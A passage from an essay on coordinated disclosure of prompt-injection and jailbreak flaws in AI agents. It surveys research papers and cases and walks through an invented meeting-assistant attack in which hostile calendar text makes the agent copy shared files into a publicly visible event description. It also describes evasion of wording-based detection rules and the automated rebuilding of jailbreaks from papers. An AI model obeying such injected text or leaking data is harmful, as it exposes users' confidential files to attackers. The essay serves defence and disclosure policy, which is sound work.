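Deployers usually benefit most from a description of the architecture. Companies could act on Guan's account of the GitHub agents, for example, without seeing his payload. Other people can also check much of such a description safely, because every step of the attack is largely ordinary software, except the one where the model follows the injected instructions. In EchoLeak's case, anyone who knew about the Teams service could have asked it to fetch a harmless outside address and seen whether it did. An attacker could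 have run the same test, so a finder has good reason to keep an open route secret while the vendor is closing it.

A finder should judge each piece of information separately, because more detail is not always more dangerous. A payload may stop working after the next model update, but a description of a forgotten relay service stays useful to attackers until someone shuts it down. General strategic guidance can also steer an automated attacker such as GPT-Red without any example payload.

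A redacted demonstration, such as a recording with the hostile text blanked out, gives organisations the kind of vivid example that Bargury wants them to see. The finder also has to check the agent's replies and logs for the hostile text, because a model may repeat what it has read. Outsiders still have to trust that the recording is genuine, but the finder can add random text to the full report and publish only its hash, to prove later that the report existed by then. The random text stops people from confirming a guess about the contents. Once the report comes out, anyone can recompute the hash and compare the two, though a match does not prove that the exploit worked.

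Detection rules that look for particular wording can help attackers, because an attacker can privately rewrite a payload until the rules no longer flag it. Rules about behaviour are harder to evade. A company worried about Guan's attack could flag any coding agent that posts something in the format of a secret key, whatever comment prompted it. An attacker might then have the agent encode the key, but the company could respond by flagging anything the agent posts after reading a key.

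Offering payloads on request means someone has to judge each request. A researcher working alone has few ways to tell a small company's security engineer from a criminal posing as one. Applicants from well-known universities and firms are the easiest to approve, but they probably need the help least. Publishing working code avoids this problem. It also lets outsiders rerun the attack after every product update and notice if a repair has stopped working, although attackers can rerun it too.

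### What researchers do in practice

*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of language technology. None declared any coordinated disclosure. About 36% provided no usable code, counting those whose links were broken or led to an empty repository. Forty-one did not discuss ethics.

The survey's count of zero coordinated disclosures is limited evidence that researchers neglected to warn vendors, because many of the papers attacked models that the researchers had trained themselves, or old public models such as BERT, where it may have been unclear whom to tell. The survey would also have missed any private report that a paper didn't mention. Its search terms covered adversarial examples, backdoors and attacks that reconstruct private data, so its figures may not apply to prompt injection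 or jailbreaks. Still, the papers that attacked newer commercial models did not mention telling the vendor either.

Lent and colleagues advise researchers to contact vendors 60 to 90 days before publication, and to release code when appropriate. They argue that withholding code mostly hurts defenders, who are too busy to rebuild an attack, while attackers will always make time to. They also suggest that anyone who thinks their code is too dangerous to release should ask whether to disclose the finding at all. This last suggestion is too strict for prompt injection, because a deployer can often act on a description of the architecture without the code.

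Papers from 2026 show more attention to disclosure but little agreement about it. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) withheld the prompts that had jailbroken three leading models, but offers them to researchers who ask. Owiredu-Ashley did not notify the vendors, reasoning that the prompts relied on widely known kinds of framing, such as presenting a request as academic research, and revealed no new technical flaw. These two decisions are hard to reconcile. If the exact wording would help attackers enough to justify withholding it, the vendors could have used it to test and train their models. Owiredu-Ashley also lists for release a model trained to write attacks, which may be more useful to an attacker than a few finished prompts.

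For *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) reported their attacks on coding agents to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with full reproduction instructions and proposed countermeasures. After the agreed waiting period, they released working payloads for all eleven attack scenarios. They did not separately report two attacks from a class that others had already made public.

Isbarov and colleagues defend the release on the grounds that anyone can find the vulnerable configurations and that the countermeasures take little effort. They write that withholding the analysis would give attackers an advantage over maintainers who do not know what to change. This is a strong argument for publishing the analysis but a weaker one for publishing the payloads, since they also say that the paper gives enough detail to understand each attack and build a defence without the released files.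 Publishing the payloads does let maintainers test a defence on their own projects and other researchers check the results.

Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues withheld more in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026). They studied injections that stay dormant until a later event triggers them, and published before they had finished notifying the affected vendors. They say the paper gives only aggregate success rates and no working payload against any named product. They are withholding the dataset, their attack generator and all product-specific details from the public until every vendor has had a standard period to respond. Vetted researchers can request the generator and a detector the team built.

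This protects the exploit's details better than the idea behind it. Any vendor not yet notified could have learned of the technique at the same time as attackers. Limiting the detector to vetted researchers makes it harder for attackers to practise against, but also keeps it from most deployers.

*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is at the open end of the range of disclosure, with a public link to the research material for its jailbreak framework.

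Owiredu-Ashley and Isbarov's team both treated public knowledge of a vulnerability class as a reason not to notify vendors. But a vendor that has known about a class for years may never have seen the particular prompt that gets past its current model. If the finder thinks the prompt is too dangerous to publish, they should send the vendor a copy.

Johann Rehberger's Month of AI Bugs, the series that Willison reviewed, followed a schedule of about one report a day in August 2025. The reports covered flaws in AI coding agents and other assistants, whether or not the vendor had fixed them. It is much harder for a vendor to dismiss an exploit as an isolated mistake when similar flaws in its competitors' products appear the same week. But a company using several of these tools has to deal with several warnings at once, some of them about flaws it can mitigate but not fix.

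### Does withholding the code work?

Researchers who publish a paper but not its code presumably hope that others will need skill and time to rebuild the attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) tested how much they need with a system that turns papers about jailbreaks into working programs. The system divides the work among three commercial AI models. The first reads the paper and writes a detailed plan, copying the paper's prompt templates word for word. The second writes the program. The third compares the program with the plan line by line and sends back a list of faults. The second and third repeat this until the third approves the program or they reach a limit.

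The system then runs the attack under conditions as close to the paper's as possible. If the success rate is more than ten points below the published one, a different AI agent looks for the cause and makes one more repair.

Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks this way without human help, in an average of 28 minutes each. On average, the copies' success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than those in the papers. Individual copies ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above, with an average absolute gap of 5.7 points, so the overall average is small partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The extra repair step may also have raised the average slightly, because only attacks that had fallen short received it.

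The system could also read the original code for 22 of the attacks. The other eight had no usable code, so it worked from the papers alone. In the published results for those eight, the average success rate was 85.6% for the copies and 90.0% for the originals. Missing code therefore offered little protection in these cases, though the eight may have been easier to rebuild than most.

A second test used five attacks that did have code. The copies succeeded 86.3% of the time when the system could read the code and 66.5% when it could not, while the original papers reported 77.0%. Having the code raised the success rate by about five percentage points for two of the attacks, but by nearly 49 for another that needs a lot of supporting software. Fang's team chose some of the five because their copies had most outperformed the originals, so the average benefit of having the code may be smaller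 than this test suggests.

Withholding prompts could still be useful despite these results, because the system had the papers' templates in both tests. A paper that omitted its templates would have given the system much less to work with. The attacks were also jailbreaks that the papers had mostly tested on older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. When Fang's team ran all 30 copies on several models, the average success rate was 74.5% on GPT-4o but 29.5% on the newer GPT-5.1. Someone rebuilding a prompt injection chain would also need access to a similar product, with the right tools connected and the route for sending data out still open.

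If a paper prints its templates, withholding the code may delay an attacker with a tool like this by only half an hour, at least for a simple attack. Defenders without such a tool have to do the same work by hand. A finder who wants to slow attackers down should leave out the exact wording and the settings that make the attack reliable. Giving success rates as a range while the exploit still works may also help, because Fang's system used the exact published rates to tell when a copy had gone wrong.

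Fang's team released their code and acknowledged that it could make misuse easier. Someone who finds an exploit can now use a tool like this to test a draft write-up. If the tool can rebuild the exploit from the draft in an afternoon, some attackers probably can too.

### Sharing with a restricted group

A finder can also give the full exploit to a few people who can use it for defence, and everyone else only the architecture. CERT/CC is the most established channel for this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely, because CERT/CC publishes advisories once fixes are out. For a pattern like IDEsaster, the finder can also send CERT/CC one report instead of negotiating with a dozen companies.

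In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. It makes reporting easier, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that it is at an early stage and depends on AI companies choosing to engage. CERT/CC cannot retrain a company's model or change how its product displays links.

The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members. This kind of agreement is useful for jailbreaks, which can work on several companies' models. It helps less with prompt injection, because deployers also need to know which permissions to remove. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum's members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it.

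Non-disclosure agreements can impede disclosure through all these channels. The terms of the OpenAI and Anthropic programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks leave it unclear whether a researcher may tell a second company about a jailbreak that also affects its model. Anyone whose technique works on several models should therefore read the terms before submitting it anywhere. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but researchers do not have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, may report the same jailbreak to other affected vendors, and may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic.

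Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that these agreements cover only full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could then tell governments and other affected companies, and could describe their work in general terms once the flaw was fixed or a deadline had passed. This would work well for injections too, since the prompt is the part deployers need least.

Restricted sharing leaves most deployers uninformed, and the exploit gets harder to keep secret as the group grows. It works best when the group uses the time before a public warning to check the claim and get a repair made. If the group has no plan for that warning, it can end up withholding the exploit from people who could have protected themselves.

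### One finding, from report to publication

Suppose that a researcher finds an injection in a hosted meeting assistant. The assistant reads calendar invitations, including those from strangers, and searches a company's shared files to prepare notes. Hostile text in an invitation makes it copy parts of those files into the event's description. Every guest can read the description, including the stranger who sent the invitation. The attack works in 30 of the researcher's 100 attempts. (The product and the figures are invented.)

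The researcher should first look for a step in the attack that someone can block. Nobody can guarantee that the model will ignore hostile invitations, but the vendor can stop the assistant from writing to any event with outside guests. The vendor accepts the report and expects the fix to take six weeks. The researcher can then test the fix without using the exploit, by asking the assistant as an ordinary user to write to such an event. If the software blocks an honest request, it should block an injected one too. The researcher will still have to look for other ways data could get out, such as meeting summaries that the assistant emails to all the guests.

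The vendor next checks whether attackers are already using the exploit by searching its logs for events that the assistant edited just after reading an outsider's invitation. It finds nothing suspicious in the past three months. A clean log is stronger evidence here than usual, because the stolen text has to pass through the vendor's own calendar system. If the search had found victims, the researcher should have warned customers within days, because attackers would already have had the exploit.

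The researcher then considers whether to tell customers immediately, since an administrator can already cut off the assistant's access to shared files or stop it from reading outside invitations. On numbers like those in the earlier worked example, a short wait is better, because attackers do not seem to know about the exploit, the vendor has given a credible date, and many customers would probably not change the setting within six weeks. In the meantime, the vendor can turn off file access by default for meetings that outsiders organise, without explaining the exploit. This also protects customers who never read security warnings.

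If the vendor had refused to fix anything, the settings would have been the only defence, and the researcher would have had little reason to delay the warning.

The warning should contain only the detail an administrator needs to act. It has to name the product and explain that a stranger's invitation can expose shared files through event descriptions, and it should identify the two settings and describe how to search for suspicious edits. It can leave out the wording of the invitation and the formatting that got it past the vendor's classifier. The researcher can test whether an administrator who has never seen the exploit can make the change from a draft alone. The researcher can also give the draft and a test account to an ordinary AI model. If the model quickly rebuilds the attack, publishing the warning before the repair would be almost as risky as publishing the payload.

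The last decision is when to publish everything else. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* offers a useful model, although it covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, not flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to share details after 30 days for critical or high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or sooner if a patch comes out. A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

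That final waiting period needs changing for a flaw that may never have a patch, because a period that begins with the patch would then never begin. The researcher should use calendar dates and give them to the vendor in the first report:

| Day | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher sends the full report to the vendor and to CERT/CC |
| 42 | The vendor expects to finish its repair |
| 44 | The researcher publishes the warning, if the repair has not already allowed an earlier one |
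| 60 | The researcher publishes the full exploit chain and the success rates before and after any repair |

Day 44 is the 30-day limit for a serious flaw plus the 14-day extension. Anthropic's later waiting period is meant to give users time to install a patch. Customers of a hosted assistant have nothing to install, so 16 days should be enough for them to change their settings and for the researcher to test the repair. If the secret leaks or somebody else reports the same chain, the researcher can move both dates earlier.

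Everything except the payload should be published automatically on day 60. The researcher can include the payload if the fix still blocks it and reworded versions fail too. If the attack still works, the researcher should publish the chain without the payload and share the exact text only with people who need it to test a defence. By then, customers will have had the information they need to protect themselves, and the vendor will no longer be able to keep the flaw secret.

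The same sequence leads to an earlier warning for attacks like the self-copying one on Copilot for Word. The vendor cannot block that attack without breaking the feature, but companies can stop employees from drafting with outside documents. The finder of such an attack should therefore warn companies as soon as it is clear that the vendor has no fix, and should leave the hidden instructions out of the warning.
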